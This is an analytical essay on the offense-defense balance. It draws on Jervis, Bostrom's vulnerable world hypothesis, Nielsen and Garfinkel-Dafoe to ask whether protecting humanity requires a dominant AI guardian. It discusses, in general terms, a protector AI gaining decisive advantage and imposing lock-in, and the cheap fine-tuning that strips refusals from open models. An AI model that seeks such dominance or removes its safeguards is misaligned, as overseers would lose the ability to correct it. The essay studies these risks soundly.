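# The Offense-Defense Balance and Whether Protecting Humanity Requires a Dominant AI

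## The offense-defense balance and the power of a protector

The offense-defense balance, a concept from the study of war, describes how hard it is to attack successfully compared with preventing or surviving the attack. Scholars usually express it as a relative cost, calling a field offense-dominant if attack is much cheaper than defense and defense-dominant if the reverse holds. Political scientists first used the concept to judge how likely states are to fight. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI), biotechnology and computer security have since used it to ask whether new technology will make destruction so much easier than protection that only one overwhelmingly powerful protector could keep humanity safe.

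Suppose a small group is building a weapon that could kill most people on Earth, and a guardian (an AI system or an institution using one) is responsible for protecting humanity and its ability to choose its own future. The guardian might not need to be strong enough to defeat everyone else combined. It might be enough, for instance, to have vaccines ready or to get governments to inspect each other's laboratories. Perhaps no single guardian is necessary, and many independent people, institutions and systems could protect humanity together (distributed defense).

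Humanity could lose its future if an attacker destroys it or if its protector takes permanent control. In the second case, called lock-in, people survive but later generations cannot change the state of affairs they inherit. More power makes a protector better able to stop an attacker but also better able to impose lock-in, so it matters how much power protection requires.

### Jervis's two variables

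The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic definition of the offense-defense balance in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own, and defense has the advantage when the reverse is true.

Jervis uses the security dilemma to explain why states that only want to keep what they have so often arm against each other. Many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, complained to the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval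 victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct. Germany's fleet was indeed directed against Britain, but German colonies and trade were already vulnerable to the British navy, whatever Britain intended.

The severity of the dilemma depends on the offense-defense balance and on whether observers can tell defensive weapons and policies from offensive ones. A line of forts cannot occupy a neighbor's land, for example, while a fleet that guards merchant ships can also blockade a port. Jervis combined these two variables into four possible worlds.

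| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive measures look alike | Most dangerous: peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors, and whoever strikes first gains | The dilemma persists, but peaceful states can often find compatible levels of arms |
| Offensive and defensive measures differ visibly | No dilemma, but aggression may pay; a build-up of offensive arms gives warning | Safest: states can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

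Both the offense-defense balance and beliefs about it matter. In 1914 Europe's leaders thought that offense had a large advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive postures, so each side hurried to mobilize first. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defense an overwhelming advantage. According to Jervis, the technology of that period would have put Europe in the safest of his four worlds if its leaders had understood it. The professionals of 1914 misjudged weapons they already had, which is a reason to doubt confident predictions about which side a new technology will favor.

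A guardian faces the security dilemma in a severe form. Jervis observes that a state that becomes invulnerable by being more powerful than most others can also exploit them, so the others grow apprehensive and arm. Good intentions are not enough to reassure them, because leaders cannot bind their successors or even their own later selves. Jervis also notes that coalitions of relative equals usually form to defend the existing order, and that a shared interest in preventing any state from dominating helps hold them together. A would-be guardian that gathers power may therefore provoke resistance and then need still more power to overcome it.

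### Measuring the balance

Critics of the theory complained that nobody had agreed on what the balance was or how to measure it. In response, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a defender has spent $100 million and an attacker needs $300 million to break through, the ratio is 3 and defense has the advantage. If the attacker needs only $10 million, the ratio is 0.1, and the defender has to spend ten dollars for every dollar the attacker spends.

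Jervis describes in words how the ratio affects arms races, and simple arithmetic can illustrate it. Let *k* be the number of dollars a state must add to offset each dollar its rival adds. If *k* is 0.5 and one state adds $100 million, its rival adds $50 million, the first state adds $25 million in reply, and so on. The total increase approaches $100 million/(1 − *k*), or $200 million, and the race dies out. If *k* is 2, the increases are $100 million, $200 million, $400 million, and so on, with no natural end. This assumes that each reply threatens the other side. If the rival builds forts that cannot attack anyone, the increases stop there.

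The offense-defense balance also depends heavily on who counts as the defender. Suppose that protecting one city against a certain attack costs $100 million and overcoming that protection costs $300 million. The ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's is then 3. But a defender of a hundred cities must spend $10 billion, while an attacker who needs to hit only one still spends $300 million, so the ratio falls to 0.03. Protection that people can copy at almost no cost, such as a fix to a widely used program, raises the ratio again. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) treat society as a whole, rather than the usual pair of rival states, as the party that AI affects. They find that exploiting an existing weakness often takes less coordination than a comprehensive defense, and that the same AI system can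 favor offense in one field and defense in another.

Real prices and force counts can mislead. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, early analysts thought that anti-tank missiles costing $20,000 each had given the defense back its advantage over tanks costing half a million dollars. Jervis reports that closer study cast doubt on this, and he declined to give a verdict. Andrew Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, cites the soldiers' rule of thumb that an invader needs three times the defender's force, but notes that attackers do not always need that much. In the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios*, an analysis of division-level battles from 1904 to 1991, outnumbered attackers with at least half the defender's force won 42 percent of 77 engagements. This weakens the rule but does not show that numbers are unimportant, because commanders choose when to attack,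 and those who attacked while outnumbered presumably had surprise or better troops.

Cost is in any case only one thing that people mean by the balance. Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates several outcomes, and in conflict over computer networks they point in different directions:

- Stability is a matter of whether either side has an incentive to attack.
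- Money seems to favor offense where defenders outspend attackers, although estimates of what an offensive operation costs differ by a factor of a million.
- Damage has been substantial in financial terms and muted in military ones. Russia relied mainly on conventional force when it invaded Ukraine.
- Coercion may favor a small country, which can threaten the many digital targets of an advanced one even if it never attacks.
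- Difficulty includes the nuisance of remembering thirty passwords or working in an office with no outside connection, a burden that no damage estimate captures.

Lohn doubts that defining a single balance for all of these is feasible or even desirable. He prefers to ask whether a new technology shifts the advantage toward offense or defense, whatever the starting point.

Nuclear weapons show how far the measures can diverge. Offense clearly dominates in terms of damage, since nobody can reliably stop a large nuclear attack. But Jervis judged the effect on stability equivalent to the primacy of the defense. Each superpower could absorb a first strike and still destroy the other, so neither gained by striking first, and the United States spent less than one percent of its national product on deterring a direct attack. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* challenges the common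 assumption that a greater offensive advantage always leaves states worse off. It models two states that choose their arms and then decide whether to attack, and finds that their welfare is highest when defense is strong, falls as offense gains, and recovers somewhat when offense is very strong. Because the model covers only two states, it is doubtful how much of it applies to thousands of private groups with little to lose.

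### Four ways to be safe

A society can be safe from an attack by blocking it, surviving it, deterring the attacker, or preventing anyone from acquiring the means to attack. These methods require very different amounts of power over other people.

A protector needs very little power to block attacks when defense has a large advantage. Jervis writes that if all states were self-sufficient islands, modest shore defenses and a small army would repel most invasions.

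A state can also survive without matching every weapon its rivals build, as long as no surprise attack can destroy it. It then has time to wait for clear evidence before it reacts. Americans disagreed about this when they considered a crash program for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country would keep a sufficient margin of safety even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while advocates thought catastrophe would then be almost certain. Jervis favors this passive kind of protection because a state cannot use it to threaten others.

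Deterrence works by making an attacker's expected losses exceed its expected gains. The defender must be able to hurt the attacker, which takes much less power than defeating everyone. The defender must also know who the attacker is, and the attacker must care about being punished. Deterrence may therefore fail against an anonymous group or one whose members are willing to die.

Prevention is the most intrusive kind of protection, because someone has to know what others are building and be able to stop them. But states of nearly equal power have sometimes achieved it by agreement. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States promised not to fortify its Pacific islands. Neither country could then easily attack the other's home territory, and neither had to defeat the other to reach the agreement. Jervis considers the arrangement at least temporarily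 successful, but adds that such treaties have been rare. A weapon that a few people could make in a small laboratory would also be much harder to control by treaty than battleships, which are large, slow to build and hard to hide.

### Decisive advantage and the singleton

Decisive advantage, at the far end of the range, is enough power to overcome everyone else combined. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, describes it as superiority sufficient for complete world domination. According to the entry, this depends on circumstances, so a technology that would have secured domination in the year 1000 might not do so today. The entry also suggests that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, perhaps because a dominant power must withstand every present and future attack. If so, an attacker needs less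 power than a guardian, and a group able to wreck civilization could still be far from able to rule it.

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) describes a related idea, the singleton, which is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would qualify. A friendly superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, would also qualify if nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans. It might stay almost invisible in daily life and enforce only a few background conditions, including security.

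A singleton is a way of organizing the world that could arise by consent or gradual drift as well as by force. Bostrom allows that all advanced cultures might converge on the same values, or that a self-enforcing moral code might spread until it was in everybody's interest to follow it. A singleton is therefore different from a decisive advantage, which one party holds over the rest.

For Bostrom, the great attraction of a singleton is that it can solve global coordination problems, such as dangerous arms races, that independent powers may be unable to solve. The great danger is that "all the eggs are in one basket." When a state adopts ruinous institutions today, its rivals may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and its reformers can point to better-run neighbors. None of these correctives would operate under a bad singleton, although a good one might deliberately preserve a variety of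 societies to reduce the risk. Bostrom adds that surveillance and mind control could produce lock-in by making a singleton permanently stable.

Between an ordinary state and a singleton there is a good deal of room, and proposals for protecting humanity differ in how much of it they use. The following scale of protector power is this reference's own:

- Parity: the protector is about as powerful as several others.
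- A lead over others who could jointly resist: the protector outmatches each rival but not all of them together. Napoleon's France was in this position, and lost in the end.
- Control of one chokepoint: the protector controls something that a dangerous activity cannot do without, such as the advanced chips on which developers train AI systems.
- Decisive advantage: the protector can overcome everyone else combined.

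The holder of a chokepoint may be weaker overall than a country with a broad lead, but it ranks higher here because it can use the chokepoint to stop others without fighting them, at least until they find a way around it.

### The argument for a dominant guardian

The case for giving a guardian the highest level of power has four premises.

1. Some attack will become both cheap and catastrophic, so that a small group could ruin civilization.
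2. Humanity cannot block that attack, survive it or deter it.
3. Only prevention remains, which means keeping everyone from acquiring the means.
4. Prevention on that scale requires decisive advantage.

If all four premises are true, only a dominant guardian can keep humanity's future choices open. Premise 3 follows from premise 2 if the four ways to be safe are the only ones. A possible fifth is removing the wish to attack. That could work with a handful of governments, but where millions of people have the means to attack, it would have to work with nearly all of them.

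One test of premise 1 is Bostrom's vulnerable world, a thought experiment about inventions that make civilization easy to destroy. Another is software security, where attackers and defenders both have AI and there is evidence on whether defenders can block attacks.

Engineered pandemics are a harder test of the blocking and survival parts of premise 2, as is mirror life, a hypothetical kind of organism built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Vitalik Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, argues for defensive technology and tests the same parts against a superintelligent attacker. The history of deterrence, from the atomic bomb to rival AI projects, bears on whether threats could prevent attacks that defenses cannot stop.

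Whether premise 4 is true matters for two kinds of proposal. Plan A and the joint control of AI chips would attempt prevention through a shared chokepoint, while other schemes would have AI systems check one another, with none of them dominant. The proposal for one aligned superintelligence, meaning one that does what its designers or users intend, accepts premise 4. It raises the question of whether a guardian with decisive advantage could be safe to live under.

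Premise 2 is more demanding than it may seem, because it requires all three kinds of protection to fail. If deterrence dissuades nine would-be attackers in ten, and defenses stop nine in ten of the rest, one would-be attacker in a hundred gets through. That holds only if the safeguards fail independently, and a shared cause could make both fail at once.

The argument is stronger over long periods, however, because small risks accumulate. A one percent chance of catastrophe each year becomes a chance of about 63 percent over a century (1 − 0.99^100). Someone who accepts premise 2 can therefore grant that every safeguard works fairly well and still expect disaster eventually.

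The same arithmetic applies to a dominant protector. If it has a one percent chance each year of turning against the people it protects, through error, corruption or a takeover from within, the chance over a century is again about 63 percent, and nobody else would have the power to correct it. Anyone who accepts all four premises still has to compare that risk with the risk of destruction, and the premises include no estimate of how likely the protector is to turn.

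## Bostrom's vulnerable world

The argument for a dominant guardian starts from the premise that some attack will become cheap and catastrophic. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom works out what would follow. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back, since nobody can un-invent a technology. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest various shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom credits to luck rather than careful policy.

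### A bomb made of glass, metal and a battery

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the process behind reactors and atomic bombs. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a different history, in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. In this history, Szilard sees the danger and tries to stop the knowledge from spreading.

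He first tries to persuade other physicists not to publish. Few will listen unless he tells them why, but telling them spreads the knowledge of how to make the bomb. Physics advances in any case, and before long any inventive science student could work it out.

Suppose Szilard then persuades the American government to ban nuclear physics outside a few secure laboratories. Officials cannot justify the ban without giving away the secret. Universities close their physics departments, and the physicists who lose their jobs wonder what could be so dangerous. Some of them work it out and tell their colleagues. An opponent of the ban publishes the secret in protest, spies carry it abroad, and foreign scientists discover it independently. If 300 people know a secret and each has a one percent chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one reveals it that year is about 95 percent.

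The government could try to confiscate the ingredients instead, but civilization cannot do without metal. If glass were banned, broken pieces would remain scattered across the landscape for years, and people would hide batteries before the police arrived. The public would probably accept such measures only after several cities had been destroyed, and enforcing them might take paid informers, raids on homes and execution on the spot. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, order breaks down and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb, although the survivors still know how.

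Every measure short of watching people fails against Bostrom's imaginary bomb because, unlike a real atomic bomb, it doesn't require a scarce material that governments can guard.

### What the hypothesis claims

According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely," unless civilization has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition, which is the one we live in, has three features:

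- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes the act.
- Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
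- Diverse motivations. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 percent that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression reduced world GDP by an estimated 15 percent or less. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to identify disasters bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. He thinks even people suspicious of surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the destruction of whole regions.

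Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks the available evidence makes it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilization is not necessarily doomed, because the devastation is likely only if the three features persist.

### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make civilization vulnerable, and they call for different remedies.

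| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nuclear bombs | Close surveillance of individuals, in every country |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to use destructive weapons | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer | Enforceable agreement among states |
| 2b | Very many actors each gain by doing slight damage | Much worse global warming | Agreement among states, with penalties for those who break the rules |
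| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk of accidental devastation | A physics experiment that converts the planet into an exotic form of matter | Caution and risk assessment by everyone able to use it |

A Type 1 vulnerability depends on how easily people can cause destruction and how much they can cause. If five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years if the same five people could make a germ in that time that kills billions from a single release. Pathogens are the most realistic candidate for a Type 1 vulnerability.

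In Type 2a the danger comes from governments with ordinary motives. If missile submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever superpower struck first would survive relatively unharmed, and mutual fear could push both toward war. Monitoring citizens would not help, and Bostrom suspects that stronger domestic control could make conflict between states worse. His remedy is a ban on the weapons, with inspections as intrusive as necessary, possibly backed by a global institution with a nuclear arsenal. Making even a few leaders more peaceable would also help. Bostrom notes that Finland and Sweden would have much less to fear from each other in the same position.

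A Type 2b catastrophe can happen without anyone intending harm. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that the temperature rises by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius rather than 3. Emissions take time to build up, so governments could punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few cheats. The difficulty is getting states to agree, because each would prefer the others to bear the cost. He guesses that if a damaging act saved people one percent of their annual income, or even less, half the world might do it.

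The 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test illustrates the kind of error behind Type 0. Scientists expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not add to the explosion. Caution protects against such errors only if less careful people do not rush ahead with the same technology.

Bostrom rejects a general halt to technology, which he thinks would itself be a catastrophe. He favors slowing dangerous inventions and speeding up protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. For instance, researchers could avoid laser methods of enriching uranium and work on detecting disease outbreaks. But if protection remains much harder than destruction, this policy can only buy time.

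### How many attacks get through

The case for watching individuals rests almost entirely on Type 1, and a simple formula captures the problem:

expected successful attacks = people able × share willing × share not stopped

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and cannot be deterred. If 100 million people are able to carry out an attack and one in a million is willing, there are 100 would-be attackers. If the police stop 99 percent of them, one attack succeeds. The required stopping rate rises with access:

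| People able | Would-be attackers | Share to stop so that only one success is expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 0% |
| 10 million | 10 | 90% |
| 100 million | 100 | 99% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 8 billion | 8,000 | 99.99% |

If the expected number of successful attacks is one and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 63 percent. If 100 million people are able to attack, reducing that chance to one percent would mean stopping 99.99 percent of attackers.

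The damage from each attack matters just as much. Suppose all eight billion people could make a bomb that kills a million, and 8,000 of them tried to use one. It would take 1,200 bombs to kill 15 percent of humanity, so a police force that stopped slightly more than 85 percent of the attackers would keep direct deaths below Bostrom's threshold, though the result would still be horrible. If a single attack could kill billions, stopping 99.99 percent of the attackers would still leave a 55 percent chance of disaster.

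The one-in-a-million figure is a guess, and the formula treats ability and willingness as unrelated. If people with the skill to carry out an attack are less likely than others to want to, the formula overstates the danger.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a system he calls the High-tech Panopticon to show what stopping nearly everyone might involve. Everybody wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name, around the neck. Its cameras and microphones upload encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If the AI detects something suspicious, it sends the recording to a monitoring station, where an officer can question the wearer or send police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both machines and human overseers monitor the officers for abuse.

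Bostrom calculates that monitoring the entire world would take less than one percent of world GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, or about $1.1 trillion a year for eight billion people. The $140 is hypothetical, not an estimate of today's cost, but the price of the analysis seems to be falling. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) roughly estimated the cost of using AI to analyze footage from 100 million security cameras in the United States. If AI examined one frame from each camera every ten seconds, at 1,000 tokens (units of data a model processes) per frame and ten cents per million tokens, it would cost about $30 billion a year, or roughly $90 per resident. Patel expects the price of a given level of AI capability to keep falling tenfold each year. His figure excludes the cost of the officers and the police,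 and one frame every ten seconds is much less than continuous video from cameras worn around everyone's necks.

Even an accurate system would flag many innocent people, because plotters are so rare. If it monitored 100 million people, caught 99 of the 100 plotters among them, and wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000, it would flag about 10,000 innocent people, or roughly a hundred for every plotter. Bostrom thinks the public would probably support locking people up at that ratio after a few great cities had been lost.

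He also concedes several dangers. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and people who think they are always on the record may become timid and conventional. A world government would share the great danger of a singleton, which is that a harmful ideology or special interest could capture it and bring about lock-in.

A surveillance system built to prevent mass destruction could also be used for other purposes. *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that China has more than 600 million surveillance cameras and describes the case of Lao Duan, who lost his job and could not repay his loans. When he visited Beijing, cameras recognized his face at a major intersection, and an electronic billboard displayed his face, name and identity number with a message that he was untrustworthy. Bostrom's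 argument supports suppressing only acts that nearly everyone abhors, which do not include failing to repay a loan.

Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build such a system after somebody discovers a black ball, because a reliable one would take many years to build, and a blogger might explain how to misuse a new laboratory result within days of its publication. He considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but admits that this amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism." As safeguards, he suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system can operate and showing officials only the information they legitimately need, but he leaves open whether these would work in practice. He adds that a system built carefully in calm times might keep a worse one from being built in a panic. Presumably this would happen only if its safeguards survived the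 panic.

### Are small groups becoming deadlier?

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that Bostrom looks for new benefits of more governance without looking equally hard for new harms. Bostrom says little about the harms because he considers them well known, but Hanson argues that future technology may create harms that nobody has yet appreciated. Hanson also warns that extreme and unlikely cases are a poor basis for policy, since one can imagine them on either side.

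Hanson objects that nobody has shown him data in which small groups become more destructive over time, whether with guns, germs or computers. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could not kill more people than one could 2,000 years ago. That depends on what counts as working alone, since a pilot who crashes an airliner relies on everyone who built it. Hanson also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of weapons' theoretical lethality. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons had about the same theoretical lethality per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

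This is good evidence against the claim that the world has been growing steadily more vulnerable, but weaker evidence against the hypothesis itself, which requires only one exceptional discovery. In Bostrom's story, a chart of small-group violence would have looked reassuring until someone made that discovery.

### Finding black balls in advance

People might not need to watch everybody if they could tell which inventions were dangerous before anyone made them. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković criticizes Bostrom for treating invention as largely random. Technologies build on one another, so researchers could map how they connect, like the technology trees in some computer games, and look for the dangerous branches. Ćirković compares this to the work of a good car mechanic, who hasn't memorized the manufacturer's documentation but knows roughly what each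 group of parts does and which are likely to fail.

The obvious difficulty is the map's enormous complexity. Ćirković answers with a list of confident pessimists who were wrong, including the philosopher Auguste Comte, who thought nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of. He admits that such examples do not prove the mapping is possible, but he puts the burden of proof on the skeptic. A more serious problem is that a map of black balls would also help anyone looking for one. The mapmakers would again face Szilard's dilemma, because they must either publish a warning that reveals the location or ask people to avoid a field without saying why. Someone must then keep people out of that field, which again requires policing and agreement among states. The map could still narrow the task from watching everyone to watching a few fields.

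Ćirković also worries that surveillance could create more people who want to destroy civilization. His example is Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who comes to despise humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death, and invites aliens to invade. If a surveillance system stops 99 percent of attackers but makes people ten times as likely to attack, it reduces successful attacks tenfold rather than a hundredfold. Ćirković's example is fictional, and he does not measure how large the effect would be. He does defend Bostrom against the charge of recommending totalitarianism, noting that Bostrom ties the severity of his measures to the size of the threat.

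His own remedy is to limit totalitarianism and deradicalize people. Bostrom expects little from this and estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from Type 1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 percent. There would be half as many attacks, but nobody knows whether it would take one attacker or 10,000 to devastate civilization. If the number needed is equally likely to fall within each of the four powers of ten in that range, halving the number of attackers lowers it by 0.3 of a power of ten, which removes about 7.5 percent of the risk.

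### Faster progress and bad protectors

Some defenders of open societies draw the opposite lesson from Bostrom's urn. They argue that most dangerous inventions have antidotes, such as vaccines and masks for viruses, and that the more inventors there are, the sooner one will find the right antidote. A government that slows research may delay the antidote along with the weapon. But an antidote can't protect people until it has been made and distributed, perhaps almost everywhere.

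The same critics doubt that a global surveillance state would reduce the risk even if it could. Governments subsidize fossil fuels despite the well-known harm, which suggests that a state able to solve a problem may still choose not to. A global state would want above all to stay in power, so it might crush dissent, block inventions that threatened its position and collect the most dangerous weapons for itself. Governments acting within their own borders have caused some of the worst massacres and famines in history.

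These are strong reasons to fear a permanent world state, but Bostrom does not recommend one on balance. He claims only that the chance of a black ball is a reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to that chance. His case for surveillance is also somewhat circular. He defines a Type 1 vulnerability as one that makes devastation extremely likely under present conditions, so any technology that vaccines or masks could handle in time does not qualify. Whether any real technology fits the definition remains in dispute.

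### The danger of an obedient AI

Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the power superintelligence confers, whether humans or machines wield it, is a more basic danger than the loss of human control that many people worry about. An AI that does exactly what its users ask would help a doomsday cultist design and release a deadly virus if asked. Developers can train the AI to refuse, but armed forces and open-source groups will disagree about which knowledge to withhold, and users can remove the refusals. Nielsen cites a 2023 experiment in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues spent a few hundred dollars on further training of an open model and made it far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents.

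In the formula, superintelligence would raise the number of people able to attack. In the 1990s, Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits, including trained scientists, tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons and killed dozens of people. Nielsen fears that AI would give such groups the competence they lacked.

Nielsen's version of the hypothesis is more extreme than Bostrom's. He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin," a cheap and easy technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90 percent of it, whereas Bostrom also counts expensive technologies and much smaller disasters. Nobody yet knows of such a recipe. Nielsen offers the example of fire to people who feel that cheap destruction on a vast scale must be impossible. One person can start a fire for free and cause millions or even billions of dollars in damage. In 2014 the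 United States spent an estimated $273 billion on protection against fire and still lost $55 billion. Fire is offense-dominant by this measure, yet countries survive it because the damage stays local and most people do not start fires.

Nielsen concludes that making an AI obedient does not make the world safe. One organization might build an aligned superintelligence, but unless it then "rises to totalitarian dominance," others will build their own and the systems will pursue conflicting aims. He thinks this would probably end in disaster without forms of governance that hardly exist today. He recommends strengthening institutions and defensive technology outside the AI companies, not dominance. He also complains that alignment work makes AI more attractive to customers and so brings the danger sooner.

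The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes replied that if the world is heading for a singleton, alignment matters most of all. Nielsen answered that alignment would still be only a means to safety, and that companies already have commercial reasons to provide it. This answer is unlikely to satisfy anyone who expects a singleton, because the singleton's aims would determine everyone's future, and enough alignment for a commercial product might not be enough for an AI with that much power.

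Nielsen grants that societies have dealt with thousands of earlier inventions by fixing problems as they appeared, and that defenders would have superintelligence too. His pessimism depends on dangerous discoveries arriving faster than institutions can respond.

### Vulnerabilities that close

A vulnerability can be temporary. In the story of the easy bomb, it opens when someone discovers how to make the bomb. Bostrom says it closes when people can affordably prevent nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or when they lose the ability to set off such explosions. If no protective technology is possible and people never lose that ability, the world stays vulnerable permanently.

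The need for a protector may therefore be temporary, and living under one for a shorter time is much less risky. If the chance that it turns on people is one percent a year, the risk is about 10 percent over ten years and 63 percent over a century. But the protector's power may outlast the danger. Officials could always point to another possible black ball as a reason to keep it, and Bostrom quotes a warning that an architecture of surveillance would be hard to dismantle. Emergency powers would need an expiry date and someone outside the protector strong enough to enforce it, but nobody would be strong enough if the protector had a decisive advantage.

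### The power the case calls for

States of roughly equal power could address Types 0 and 2b if they could agree on a remedy and enforce it. Type 2a requires more, because an agreement has to hold even when a state has strong reasons to break it. A coalition able to overpower any violator would be enough. Bostrom writes that a single dominant superpower would "theoretically" be enough too, if it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. A superpower could also act faster than a coalition, but his argument doesn't make it the only option.

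Type 1 requires each government to have extraordinary control over its own citizens, but no government has to be stronger than its neighbors. However, every country has to take part. Suppose that all eight billion people are able to attack, one in a million is willing, and the police stop 99 percent of attackers everywhere except in one country with one percent of the world's population, where they stop none. About 79 attacks succeed from the policed countries and 80 from the unpoliced one, so one small country that doesn't take part roughly doubles the total.

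Someone would need the power to compel that holdout. If it were a small country, a coalition would be enough, even if its members were at parity or one held only a lead over the others. A nuclear-armed great power could probably resist anything short of decisive advantage, whether held by one state or jointly by the rest of the world. If the weapon depends on a scarce ingredient, as real atomic bombs do, controlling the supply of that ingredient may be enough, without making everyone wear a surveillance camera.

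## Software security when attackers and defenders both have AI

Breaking into a computer, like building the nuclear bomb Bostrom imagines, requires no scarce materials that could be guarded. But a developer can fix a software flaw once and send the fix to every user, and no comparable fix can protect a city from a nuclear explosion. AI can help both attackers and defenders find flaws, so its effect on security depends on what happens when both sides improve together.

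### When both sides improve

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses an example like this one to show that the balance can depend on how much both sides invest, not only on the ratio between their investments. Suppose a country can afford to wall off only half of its border, so an invader walks around the end of the wall. If both countries double their spending, the wall covers the whole border and the invader has to break through it. The defender is now much safer, even though the ratio of spending hasn't changed.

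They describe a conflict with a contest success function, which gives the attacker's expected success for any pair of investments:

E[S] = F(A, D)

Here A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and S is a measure of success, such as the territory an army takes. One can increase A and D in a fixed ratio and calculate whether the attacker does better or worse. One can also calculate the ratio of investments needed for a given level of success. Glaser and Kaufmann's measure of the balance is essentially a special case of this ratio, in which success means taking territory with certainty.

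In the software version, the attacker is looking for zero days, which are flaws that the program's developers and users do not know about. The defender is everyone with an interest in repairing the program. If it has N flaws, and A and D are the numbers of flaws that each side's effort would be expected to find, then the attacker's expected number of zero days is:

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

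The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of all flaws that the defender misses. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that the number of flaws each side finds grows in proportion to its effort until it has found them all.

When both sides make little effort, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use nearly every flaw it finds. As both sides improve, the attacker at first finds more flaws that the defender has missed. Eventually the defender finds so many that few remain for the attacker to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they find it in ground invasions too. Larger armies first let an attacker push more troops through weakly held stretches of a border, and then let the defender hold every stretch with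 enough troops.

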